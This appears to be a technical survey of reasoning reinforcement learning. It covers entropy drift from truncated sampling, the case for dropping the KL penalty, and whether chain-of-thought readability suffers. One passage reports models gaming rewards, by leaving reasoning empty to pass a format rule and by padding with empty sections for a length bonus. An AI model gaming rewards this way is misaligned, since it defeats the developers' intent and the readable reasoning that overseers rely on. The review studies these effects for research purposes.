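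Score centering also works for mismatches that have no kept set to replay, such as a sampler that runs at lower numerical precision, which were Marek and Ryabinin's main target. With a 30-billion-parameter model and a mildly quantized sampler, uncorrected training did as well as every correction over 800 steps, but score centering outperformed the alternatives as the quantization became more severe. Score centering needs the sampler's probabilities for more than the drawn token, but logging either the top 128 or the top 32 matched the full calculation.

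*Regularized Score Centering* (2026) finds that learning suffers when the code only approximates the average score, and that the method can degrade as the sampler falls further behind the policy.

### Which way entropy moves

The soup example suggests a rule: positive advantages under truncation make the policy more certain and negative ones make it less certain. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove it. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for reasoning RL.) If every token gets an extra advantage c, the entropy at a position changes on average by

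ΔH ≈ −η c δ(μ)

where η is the learning rate and δ, the sharpness gap, depends on the sampler and the policy. To compute it, give each token the value u(x) = π(x)(log π(x) + H), which is positive for tokens more probable than e^(−H) and negative for the rest. δ is the average of u under the sampler minus its average under the policy.

The theorem says that δ is positive for any sampler that favours likely tokens more than the policy does, which covers top-k, top-p, min-p and temperatures below 1. It is negative for samplers that do the reverse, such as a temperature above 1. For the soup policy the values are:

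| Sampler | Sharpness gap δ |
|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | +0.011 |
| Min-p, 0.25 | +0.038 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | +0.090 |
| Temperature 0.5 | +0.107 |
| Temperature 2 | −0.065 |

Applying a temperature above 1 and then truncating can have an effect of either sign. The theorem also doesn't cover a minimum length in general, because the end-of-text token that a minimum length bans may be a likely one.

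The extra advantage c comes largely from response length. In a group with four correct responses of 500 tokens and four wrong ones of 2,000, the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, which sum to zero over the responses. But if the loss weights every token equally, the average advantage over tokens is −0.3, because the wrong responses contain four times as many tokens. Under truncated sampling, this negative average steadily pushes entropy up.

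How the code handles unfinished responses can reverse the direction of the entropy change. Suppose the four wrong responses were wrong because they hit the length limit. Some recipes count such responses in the average reward but leave them out of the loss. Only the four correct responses then contribute to the loss, each with an advantage of +0.5, and entropy falls. Under plain sampling, whether the loss includes unfinished responses hardly affects entropy.

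Wang and colleagues also identify a smaller source of drift. Failed responses tend to pass through positions where the policy is less confident and δ is larger, so their negative advantages get more weight. Making the tokens' advantages average to zero doesn't remove this drift.

### A collapse within 50 steps

Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics without a KL penalty, sampling with top-k 20 followed by top-p 0.95. When responses that reached the 2,048-token limit counted as failures, accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% after 25 steps and to zero after 50. By then the entropy was around 5 nats per token, equivalent to a choice among about 150 equally likely tokens.

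The table gives average accuracies and the range of final entropy across seeds. Every run started at an entropy of about 0.30 nats. The sampler used the same truncation unless the table indicates otherwise.

| Training rule | Accuracy, step 25 | Step 50 | Step 100 | Final entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-length responses count as failures | 28.1% | 0% | stopped at 50 | 4.4–5.5 |
| Same, with tokens' advantages averaging zero | 55.7% | 23.0% | 22.2% | 4.5–6.5 |
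| Over-length responses left out of the loss | 64.6% | 65.1% | 64.8% | 0.07 |
| Policy renormalised over the kept set | 55.9% | 61.7% | 69.2% | 0.21–0.26 |
| Baseline also weighted by each response's δ | 62.5% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 0.20–0.29 |
| One corrective shift per batch | 59.6% | 66.5% | 70.4% | 0.14–0.20 |
| Plain sampling, tokens' advantages averaging zero | 58.4% | 65.7% | 69.7% | 0.22–0.26 |

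In the second row, the easiest repair, setting the average advantage to zero, only delayed the explosion by 17 or 18 steps, because the smaller source of drift reinforces itself. Wang and colleagues exactly solve a simplified model of top-k sampling in which probability leaks out of the kept set at a rate proportional to x²(1 − x), where x is the share already outside. The leak is therefore about 72 times as fast at 30% as at 3%. Drift in the other direction slows as it proceeds, which fits the third row, where entropy fell to 0.07 and stayed there.

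The fixes that held near 70% either removed the mismatch or cancelled its first-order effect on entropy at every step. Wang and colleagues also started some runs from a policy with artificially raised entropy, to test whether high entropy grows by itself. The entropy kept rising under truncation but returned to normal under plain sampling.

An experiment at 9 billion parameters continued a run that had already trained for 20 steps without a correction. Ten more uncorrected steps lowered held-out accuracy from 78.7% to 75.3%. Renormalising over the kept set instead raised it to 84.2%, which is 8.8 points above the uncorrected result before rounding, and plain sampling reached 84.0%. The 8.8-point gain was positive for all four seeds, but its 95% interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.1 points. Some of the gain may be recovery from the damage of the first 20 steps, so a run corrected from the start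 might show a smaller difference.

The theory also assumes small gradient steps and a policy whose logits at each position are independent. Real networks don't have independent logits, and the Adam optimiser can reverse the effect at individual positions. A second model, OLMo-3-7B, moved in the predicted directions but only about an eighth as far. The runs lasted at most 100 steps, used two to four seeds and covered only mathematics. Accuracy and entropy also don't directly show how the text reads. Even so, I would be surprised if the danger were limited to the 2B runs, because the contrast in them is so large and Microsoft AI saw quick divergences in a far larger model.

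### Why importance ratios don't help

Importance ratios, the standard correction for a sampler that differs from the policy, don't remove the drift caused by truncation. For every token a truncated sampler can draw, the ratio π(x)/μ(x) equals the kept mass π(S). In the soup example, the ratio is 0.70 for both "and" and "but", so multiplying by it only shrinks the drift by 30%.

In a real run the kept mass is close to 1, so the ratio changes almost nothing. The kept mass averaged 0.99 in Wang and colleagues' 2B runs, and using exact ratios left 98% of the drift, measured as the difference in entropy between the two rules for over-length responses. Making four clipped updates on each batch, as PPO often does, amplified the effect sevenfold. The sampling program can also disable the correction unnoticed. By default, vLLM returns log-probabilities from before truncation, which make the ratio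 1.

Wang and colleagues cite a similar result from the developers of TRL, who trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 300 steps with top-p 0.95 and top-k 512. Entropy ended at 3.63 nats even with importance ratios against the truncated distribution, compared with 0.54 after renormalisation and 0.69 with top-p set to 1. These were single runs, but the difference is large.

### Top-p, top-k and temperature

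Top-p is safer than top-k here because, as with the KL bonus, it limits how much probability the sampler can discard. At each position, the total drift in the logits is at most 2η|c|(1 − p), which is 0.1η|c| at p = 0.95. With top-k, the drift can approach 2η|c|, twenty times that limit.

The limit reduces the risk from top-p but does not eliminate it. When Wang and colleagues dropped top-k and kept top-p at 0.95, with the tokens' advantages averaging zero, entropy peaked at 1.4 to 1.7 nats and then fell. Accuracy after 100 steps averaged 60.5%, much higher than with both filters but below the corrected runs. Even with top-p at 0.99, 28% of the difference between the two rules for over-length responses remained.

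Using different temperatures for sampling and training causes the same kind of drift as truncation. In the 2B runs, sampling at 0.7 pushed entropy in the same directions as truncation, and sampling at 1.2 reversed them. Dividing the logits by the sampling temperature in the training code fixes this, leaving only 2% of the effect at 0.7. Exact importance ratios also work for temperature alone, since every token remains possible, but clipping them brings some of the drift back. If a run uses both temperature and truncation, the training code has to divide the logits by the temperature before applying the truncation mask.

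### What frameworks and recipes do

Wang and colleagues read the source code of 19 trainers in 18 reinforcement learning frameworks, without running any of it. Most sample plainly by default and divide by the temperature, so the trouble starts when a user turns truncation on. These are some of the settings they found in 2026:

| Trainer | Default temperature, top-p, top-k | Divides by temperature | Correction for truncation |
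|---|---|---|---|
| VeRL | 1, 1, off | Yes | Score centering, off by default |
| OpenRLHF | 1, 1, off | Yes | None |
| TRL, GRPOTrainer | 1, 1, off | Yes | None |
| TRL, AsyncGRPOTrainer | 1, 1, off | Yes | Automatic mask replay |
| SkyRL | 1, 1, off | Yes | Mask replay, off by default |
| Prime-RL | 1, 1, off | Yes | Automatic mask replay |
| NeMo-RL | 1, 1, off | Yes | Recomputes the kept set |
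| ROLL | 0.95, 0.7, 50 | No | None |

ROLL's defaults combine all the mismatches described here. Truncation can also come from outside the framework. Megatron-LM's trainer sends no top-k value, so the server appears to use the value in the model's configuration file, which is 20 for Qwen3.

Recomputing the kept set during training saves storage, but small numerical differences can put the sampled token just outside the recomputed set, where its log-probability is minus infinity. Wang and colleagues saw this for about 0.06% of tokens, or roughly five in an 8,000-token response, and prevented it by always adding the sampled token to the set.

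They also collected 123 technical reports, papers and public recipes. Fifty-five entries in their main count disclosed how they sampled during training, and 7 of those (13%) had an uncorrected mismatch. Of the 55, 46 sampled without truncation at a matched temperature, 2 used a temperature that the training code ignored, and 7 truncated, 5 of them without correction. Mismatch is therefore uncommon in public recipes mainly because few of them truncate. Most reports on large models didn't disclose their settings, so the 13% is weak evidence about commercial training runs.

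### Choosing between plain sampling and replay

Plain sampling at a temperature of 1 needs no masks and works in every framework, and importance ratios remain valid because the sampler can draw anything the policy can. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, turned off top-p to keep these ratios valid in a study of rollouts from older policies. Some methods also need plain samples for other calculations. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization*, estimate the constant Z in the formula for the best policy by averaging over responses from the reference model, and truncated sampling could bias that estimate.

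Plain sampling also lets the policy sample an unusual but useful word that truncation may rule out. However, it occasionally produces an absurd token, and longer responses are more likely to contain one.

Truncation with replay keeps those tokens out of the rollouts, and Microsoft AI, DeepSeek and Xiaomi all chose it for large reasoning models. The sampling program must export the kept sets, the training code must apply them, and the finished model must be sampled with the same truncation. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it was no more accurate than plain sampling. The reasons to use it are therefore cleaner text and stability in very long responses, for which the published evidence is mostly developers' experience.

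Plain sampling is the better default for responses of a few thousand tokens. For much longer responses, or if stray foreign words keep appearing, top-p at about 0.97 with recorded masks is worth the extra work. Top-k has too little benefit to justify its larger drift if replaying the masks fails.

A temperature slightly below 1 is a compromise that needs no masks. If one token has a probability of 0.9, a temperature of 0.7 makes a token with a probability of 0.0001 more than 40 times rarer. The training code must also divide the logits by 0.7, and the finished model should run at 0.7 because the rewards shaped the distribution at that temperature. Truncation should stay off unless the training code has mask replay or score centering.

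## Why many reasoning recipes drop the KL penalty

A run with β = 0 needs no reference model or KL estimator. Three open recipes for reasoning RL set β to 0 in March 2025. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, modifies GRPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes GRPO's divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary PPO. Later recipes often adopted the change from these, as *UloRL* (2025) did from DAPO for very long outputs. The developers gave several reasons for dropping the penalty, some much better supported than others.

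### An answer checker is harder to fool

Liu and colleagues argue that RLHF needs the KL penalty because a reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from the reference. A program that checks a final answer against the known solution does not become less reliable in this way, so they see no need to keep the policy close to the reference.

*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) had already tested this on a number puzzle, using PPO with β = 0. Performance rose steadily when the reward came from the puzzle's true rules. With a learned reward model, it rose for 2,500 steps and then fell below where it had started, as the policy began to generate responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. Adding a KL penalty to the reward-model runs didn't solve the problem, because a strong penalty blocked learning and a weak one still let performance drop.

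This is good evidence that an accurate reward makes the penalty unnecessary for accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues' results with rule-based rewards, described earlier, also support this. But the argument doesn't extend to the wording of the reasoning, which the checker doesn't evaluate.

Models can also exploit rules that cover more than the answer. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that left its reasoning section empty and still met the format rule. When the developers added a reward for length, some responses earned it by adding more empty sections. For this reason, Hu and colleagues avoided format rewards and rewarded only the correct answer.

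### Long reasoning moves far from the starting model

*DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary for a different reason. RLHF is supposed to adjust a model's behaviour without changing it much, whereas a model that learns to reason at length can end up far from where it began. Some of that movement may not be useful, however, and *DAPO* doesn't test removing the penalty separately. Its published comparison starts from GRPO at 30% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, and adds five other changes one at a time to reach 50%.

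*Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, describes the penalty as restraining the policy too little rather than too much. Under GRPO, the policy diverged substantially from the reference model even with the penalty, so Mistral considered keeping the reference model a waste of compute.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) has the clearest evidence that a KL penalty can limit the policy's improvement. The developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model in two stages, using a k3 penalty in the loss at β = 0.001 for the first. For the second, they continued from that checkpoint both with the same penalty and without it. With the penalty, the KL fell rapidly toward zero and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved little, so they set β to 0 for all their released models.

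This pull is surprisingly strong for such a small β. Part of the reason may be that k3 produces very large updates for tokens that the policy has made rare, but the experiment didn't compare k3 with other estimators. It also kept the original model as the reference throughout. Resetting the reference between stages would have been another way to let the policy keep moving away from the original model.

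### The reference model uses memory and compute

The KL penalty requires a reference model, which adds a real but modest amount of memory and compute to training. A reference model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, most of the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU. Training a policy of the same size commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state, or 512 gigabytes, so the reference model adds about an eighth. It needs only a forward pass over each rollout, which is roughly a third of the arithmetic of an update.

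On small systems, that eighth can determine whether a recipe keeps the KL penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a recipe for science and mathematics problems, dropped the KL term because the policy and the reference model together didn't fit on two H100 GPUs. This is a good reason to drop it, but it doesn't show whether the penalty would have helped.

Training runs that use LoRA can have a reference model without storing a second full copy of the weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, so switching those matrices off restores the starting model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used LoRA with a KL coefficient of 0.001 to train on school mathematics.

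### The penalty slows exploration

Hu and colleagues tested the penalty most directly, by training a 7-billion-parameter model with the KL term in the loss, with it in the reward, and without it. The run without it had the highest average accuracy across two mathematics tests and a science test, and its responses grew longest. They also reported that this run was the most stable and that dropping the term left fewer settings to tune. Leaving out the KL loss also worked better in a further experiment with a Llama model. They published these comparisons as training curves without final scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

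Their 32-billion-parameter model, trained without the penalty, scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's R1-Zero recipe had reached 47.0% from the same base model with ten times as many training steps. The two recipes differ in too many ways to credit the missing penalty, but the result shows that a run can work without it. The model also scored 84.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 83.3% for the base model. Mistral similarly found that instruction following and tool use stayed the same or improved. Neither team's training seems to have eroded such abilities, a common worry when there is no reference model.

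Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, examined how the penalty interferes with exploration. They taught a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits by writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to extend this to eight digits. The model only had to change its behaviour at a few critical tokens, where it tended to treat the number as shorter than it was, and a mistake there made the answer wrong. With an ordinary KL penalty, the probability of the right choice at these tokens often rose and then fell back to its original level.

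Despite the title, they kept the penalty and made it weaker where the reference model was unsure. Each token's log-ratio gets the weight

((H_max − H) / H_max)^b

where H is the reference model's entropy at that position, H_max is the largest possible entropy, and b is a setting. The fraction in brackets measures the reference's certainty. In the seven-digit model it was 0.13 lower at critical tokens than elsewhere. If it is 0.99 at an ordinary token and 0.86 at a critical one, then b = 10 gives weights of 0.90 and 0.22.

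The weighted penalty clearly beat the ordinary one over a wide range of b. Vassoyan and colleagues didn't report a run with no penalty, so the result supports making the penalty more selective rather than removing it (β = 0). They also acknowledge that their model and task are far simpler than usual.

The weighting could make the penalty less effective against gibberish in ordinary prose. At the start of a sentence, a reference model may spread its probability over many sensible words and give nonsense almost none. With GPT-2's vocabulary, an entropy of 5.4 nats makes the certainty about 0.5. At b = 10 the weight is then 0.001, so a nonsense word would incur about a thousandth of its usual penalty.

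### Small penalties make little difference to accuracy, with exceptions

Several other comparisons found that the KL penalty had little effect. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO averaged 53.4% accuracy on five mathematics tests with the penalty and 54.0% without it. Its average response length was 763 tokens with the penalty and 779 without it. *Echo Chamber* (2025) found that 150-million-parameter models performed about as well with a KL coefficient of 0 as with 0.001.

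A stronger KL penalty doesn't reliably produce cleaner text. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared β = 0.04, GRPO's original default, with 0.001. The smaller value was better on three of four tasks, by 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points, and 0.6 points worse on the fourth. At 0.04, responses suddenly became very long for about 200 steps, and many were nonsense, before training returned to normal. k3's large updates are again a possible cause, since their size is proportional to β.

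Removing the penalty entirely can make training collapse. This happened easily at β = 0 with the visual-spatial model described above, which answers questions about the layout of a scene, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented it. The model's developers suspected that the task was responsible.

These studies mostly measured accuracy, reward and response length. The nonsense in the satellite experiment was discovered because the responses grew long enough to slow training. Most of these results would not show if a policy's wording got worse without affecting its answers or their length.

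### Recipes that keep the penalty

Some recipes kept the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists six recipes without the KL loss and two with it. Those two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, also improved substantially. *Logic-RL* (2025) moved the KL term from the reward to the loss and switched to k3, partly because k3 can't be negative, which the earlier sections showed is a poor reason to prefer it.

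*DeepSeek-V3.2* keeps a KL term but varies its strength by domain. DeepSeek found that mathematics and some other domains may do better with a weak penalty or none. This makes sense because training uses rules to score reasoning and agent tasks but a reward model to score general tasks, where the original worry about unreliable scores still applies.

That worry is even greater when the reward doesn't depend on any outside judgement. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) rewards a model for its own confidence and describes the KL penalty as critical in that setup.

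Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, studied tasks whose answers no program can check, such as written proofs. For each question, they rewarded the model's reasoning according to the log-probability the model then assigned to a reference answer. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models and used no KL term in the main runs.

On proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting tokens. Perplexity on the reference answers fell from 3.62 to 3.04, but supervised training with no reasoning also reached 3.04. Before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability for the answer, which explains why training initially shortened the reasoning.

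Raising the KL coefficient preserved the reasoning but made the reference answers less probable. Directly penalizing short reasoning had the same drawback. On these tasks, the KL penalty therefore kept the policy's text like the reference model's, as intended, but worsened the score. Whether the penalty is worthwhile depends on whether anyone needs the reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues couldn't fully explain why longer reasoning didn't help, and suggested that much longer training might change the result.

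The table lists choices in reports from late 2025 and 2026.

| Report | Date | β | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | December 2025 | Varies by domain, sometimes 0 | k3 in loss, with importance ratio |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues, checkable answers | February 2026 | 0.001 | GRPO's k3 in loss |
| Kwiatkowski and colleagues, other answers | February 2026 | 0 in main runs | None |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) | March 2026 | Above 0 | k1 |
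| *CatalyticMLLM* | May 2026 | Above 0 | k1 in loss |
| *Aryabhata 2* | May 2026 | 0 | None |

Composer 2 works through very long coding tasks, and its developers wanted to keep training stable when rollouts come from older policies. The entries for Composer 2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 show that developers of large models still use a KL term, but they don't help in choosing its coefficient.

Two other entries have weaker KL penalties than they appear to. For their ordinary reinforcement learning runs, Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave a correct answer a reward of 100 and didn't divide by the standard deviation. Their β of 0.001 is therefore equivalent to 0.00001 with a reward of 1.

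*CatalyticMLLM* includes the KL penalty to prevent language degradation and format drift, but its formula puts k1 in the loss. If the code differentiates the formula as written, the penalty only subtracts β from every advantage and, as explained earlier, does not pull the policy toward the reference model.

### What still restrains a run with β = 0

Even without the penalty, any drift from the starting model's language is gradual. Training can reinforce only what the policy samples, and a token with a probability of one in a billion will rarely appear in a rollout. Several other parts of the recipe also slow the drift.

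Clipping limits how far a token's probability is pushed on each batch, relative to the policy that generated that batch, so the changes can add up over many batches. If a word in the wrong language starts at a probability of 0.001 and training keeps raising its probability, it can pass 0.5 after 35 batches with the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio. *DAPO* raises the limit to 1.28 so that rare tokens can grow faster, which reduces the number of batches to 26. *Magistral* uses limits of 1.26 to 1.28 for the same purpose.

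Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, attribute some instability and reward hacking to clipping. They replace it with a smooth penalty that, like clipping, limits the size of each update without pulling the policy toward the original model. The penalty matched clipping on reasoning benchmarks and kept training stable for longer.

A KL penalty can have the same limitation if it uses the wrong reference. In experiments on models trained from scratch, *Target Policy Optimization* applied a β of 0.04 to the divergence from the policy that had just generated the rollouts. Without this term, GRPO's error increased during training when the reward came only at the end. This result shows that limiting each update is useful, but it isn't evidence for keeping a frozen reference.

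*DAPO* and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* both use a learning rate of one millionth. With the Adam family of optimisers, an update at that rate changes each weight by roughly a millionth, so the 1,200 steps of Hu and colleagues' largest run could move a weight by about 0.001. Short runs also limit drift, but neither the learning rate nor the length of the run changes its direction, so the policy drifts further if training continues.

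Fresh rollouts help as well. Hu and colleagues made one policy update per batch. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* compared one update with two and four. Entropy fell gradually with one update, but the extra updates made it collapse within a few steps and lowered final accuracy.

Its developers also tried to keep entropy up directly with a bonus, but the coefficient was hard to set. A value of 0.0001 was too small to stop the collapse, and values from 0.0005 to 0.01 made entropy rise sharply until the model broke down. They settled on a controller that turns the bonus on only when entropy falls to 0.2 nats. They suspected that an entropy bonus raises the probability of many unintended tokens because it applies to the whole vocabulary.

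None of these measures reverses a bad behavior that doesn't affect the reward. Suppose the wrong-language word has reached a probability of 0.5, and answers are equally likely to be correct with or without it. Its average advantage is then the same as the right word's, so the word's probability changes only through random drift.

When a word doesn't affect whether the answer is correct, a KL penalty still pushes the policy back toward the reference. If the reference gives the word a probability of 0.001, then k1 is 6.2 when the policy draws it and −0.7 when it draws something else. At β = 0.001, choosing the word lowers the reward by about 0.007 points relative to the alternatives. That is tiny next to the 1 point for a correct answer, but the effect is consistent. Averaged over about 21,000 responses, fewer than three of *DAPO*'s batches, it would be as large as the random error from the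 answers' rewards. It also weakens as the word returns to its original probability. This is the best argument for a small β in reasoning RL, though accuracy tests are poorly suited to detecting the benefit.

Recipes without the penalty instead directly correct faults their developers have noticed. *DAPO* found that overlong responses often contained gibberish and repeated words. GRPO averages the loss within each response, so a token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens counts a twentieth as much as one in a wrong answer of 500. *DAPO* weights all tokens equally, which raised accuracy by only one point but made the growth in length healthier. It also penalises responses that approach the length limit. Mistral adds 0.1 to the reward when a classifier judges that the question, reasoning and answer are all in the same language. This largely stopped the language mixing seen in its early experiments,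 but it doesn't address reasoning that stays in one language and is still hard to follow.

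## Whether dropping the penalty makes reasoning harder to read

People and monitoring programs read a model's reasoning to find mistakes and signs of unwanted behaviour. If training without a KL penalty makes that reasoning harder to follow, accuracy scores won't show it. The claim to test is that a run with β = 0 ends with less readable reasoning than an otherwise identical run with β > 0.

No published experiment appears to have fairly tested whether dropping the penalty makes reasoning harder to read. Researchers would need to train several policies with the penalty and several without it, from the same starting model and on the same questions. They would then sample all the policies with the same settings and measure how well people or other models can follow the reasoning. The policies should also be about equally accurate when compared, because a more capable model may write differently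 for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

Two experiments from 2026 come fairly close to testing this. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty, measured in four ways, with and without a KL penalty at β = 0.005. In a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the penalty delayed the collapse of response length but didn't prevent it. Longer responses aren't necessarily clearer, so this result is only weak evidence about readability.

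*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) gradually trains a model to reason in the language of the question. Late in training, when nearly all the reasoning has to be in that language, the method adds a KL penalty and resets the reference model. Leaving out both steps lowered performance substantially, but the experiment didn't test the two steps separately or measure readability.

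### R1-Zero had a penalty and still read poorly

Language mixing evidently doesn't depend on dropping the KL penalty. R1-Zero, the best-known case of unreadable reasoning, was trained with the penalty, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes its reasoning as poorly readable and mixed in language. *Logic-RL* also kept the penalty, and its model often used Chinese tokens even though all the training data was in English. Mistral's early experiments mixed English, Chinese and Russian words, and the final *Magistral* recipe has no penalty.

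R1-Zero's penalty was extremely weak, however. Its β was 0.001, and training used a new reference model every 400 steps, which makes 26 stages over 10,400 steps. If each stage had reached its optimum, the result would be the same as one stage with a β of about 0.00004. DeepSeek replaced the reference to balance exploration against stability, since a policy can move far from its starting point over thousands of steps.

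Suppose a Chinese word has a probability of 0.001 where an English word would do, and training raises that probability by 30% in each stage. After 26 stages it is about 0.92, and the word's log-ratio to the original model is 6.8 nats. If the reference is instead reset at the start of each stage, the log-ratio never exceeds 0.26 nats, which at β = 0.001 is 0.00026 points of reward. The penalty would therefore do little to prevent the Chinese word from becoming the usual choice.

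The original reference wasn't ideal either, because penalizing divergence from a model that readily switches between two languages gives limited protection against switching. DeepSeek trained this base model mostly on Chinese and English text and suggests that this may have caused the mixing. R1-Zero shows that a tiny penalty with a moving reference doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence about a penalty with a fixed, readable reference.

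### Rewards for staying in one language

For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a language consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If 50 of 1,000 words are in the wrong language, this part of the reward is 0.95 instead of 1. DeepSeek adds it directly to the rest of the reward.

Because of GRPO's normalisation, the language reward has most of its effect on questions that the policy already answers reliably. Suppose all 16 responses to a question are correct and their language rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so a response that scores 0.02 above the average has an advantage of 1. If half the responses are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and the same 0.02 adds only 0.04 to the advantage.

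DeepSeek tested the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from the same readable examples as R1. During reinforcement learning, language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward left accuracy about the same on mathematics and slightly lower on coding. DeepSeek accepted the small loss in accuracy because people prefer the more readable output.

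Mistral's 0.1-point reward, described in the previous section, uses a classifier instead of a word count. Mistral first removes mathematical notation and program code, which could confuse the classifier. It also translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages. The model then learned to reason in the user's language, including languages outside those six, with little mixing of languages.

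*Magistral* reports no loss of reasoning performance from these changes, but the model scored 73.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems in English and between 63.7% and 69.3% on translations. Mistral suggests that the model may do worse on the translations because it has to reason in the question's language. The starting model had a similar gap, though, so the language reward may have lowered scores little or not at all.

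A classifier that judges the whole response can easily misclassify text that mixes languages. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* gives the example of M-Thinker, a multilingual reasoning model, answering a Thai mathematics question. Its response switched constantly between English and Chinese, yet the detector classified it as Thai with a confidence above 99.9999%. The answer was correct, so the response could earn the full reward for both accuracy and language.

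*AdaMame* (2026) found the same weakness in a common measure of language consistency. The measure checks only a response's main language, so a response with a lot of text in another language can still get a perfect score. The paper's alternative is the harmonic mean of the share of lines and the share of words in the right language. If 90% of lines pass but only 50% of words do, the score is 0.64.

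Even a reliable language reward doesn't fix every readability problem. DeepSeek generated examples for further fine-tuning from R1's first reinforcement learning stage, which used both the language reward and the KL penalty. It still found some of the output "chaotic and difficult to read" and filtered out responses with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

### A judge's scores and a faulty host

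Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, collected reasoning from 14 models and had GPT-4o score its readability, with higher scores for less readable text. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and Alibaba's QwQ 3.78. The final answers were readable even when the reasoning was not.

These scores can't show that dropping the KL penalty does harm, because DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 with a KL penalty. The scores also depended heavily on which company hosted the model. R1's weights are public, and many companies host it. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated Jose's R1 experiment with the same code but used Novita as the host instead of Targon. R1 answered each of 100 graduate-level science questions three times, without seeing the answer choices.

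| Result for R1 | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (higher is less readable) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response in the rerun scored above 5, whereas Jose reported 29.4% above 7. The accuracy figures suggest that the first host ran the model badly. On questions where Jose's responses averaged 7 or more, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% in the rerun. Both hosts apparently stored the weights in the same 8-bit format, so low precision alone doesn't explain the difference. The exact fault is unknown.

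Changing the host moved R1's score by 2 points, while the gap between R1 and R1-Zero was only 0.29. Differences that small are not reliable evidence about training recipes unless someone first checks that each host reproduces the model's known accuracy. A badly configured server is another kind of sampler mismatch, because it samples text from a distribution that training never produced.

Jose has since accepted that faulty hosting undermines some of the paper's conclusions, but thought the results for Alibaba's model might be less affected. Jose also acknowledged that the judge gave some readable reasoning too high a score because it was hard to follow. A judge needs to distinguish text that is hard to follow from text that is unreadable, since a correct proof in topology may be opaque to most people without being gibberish.

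A hosting company's mistake can't explain every example, because OpenAI serves its own models and some of their published reasoning is very strange. *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's o3. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces GPT-5 reasoning from an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The line "Ear illusions" appears in the middle of what seems to be a coding task. People choose such excerpts because they are striking, so they don't show how often this happens, and they come without a matching run at a different β.

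### Whether another model can follow the reasoning

Two studies test whether another model can use the reasoning, instead of asking a judge for an opinion. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 responses from 12 open models to mathematics, science and law-school logic questions. They gave increasingly long openings of each response to two small models, which had to continue the reasoning and answer the question. A response's transfer utility is the small models' average accuracy over all its openings.

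More accurate models tended to have slightly lower transfer utility (rank correlation −0.39), though there were large exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model and ranked 11th on transfer utility, but Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and first on transfer utility.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank on transfer utility (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
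| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 10 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 |

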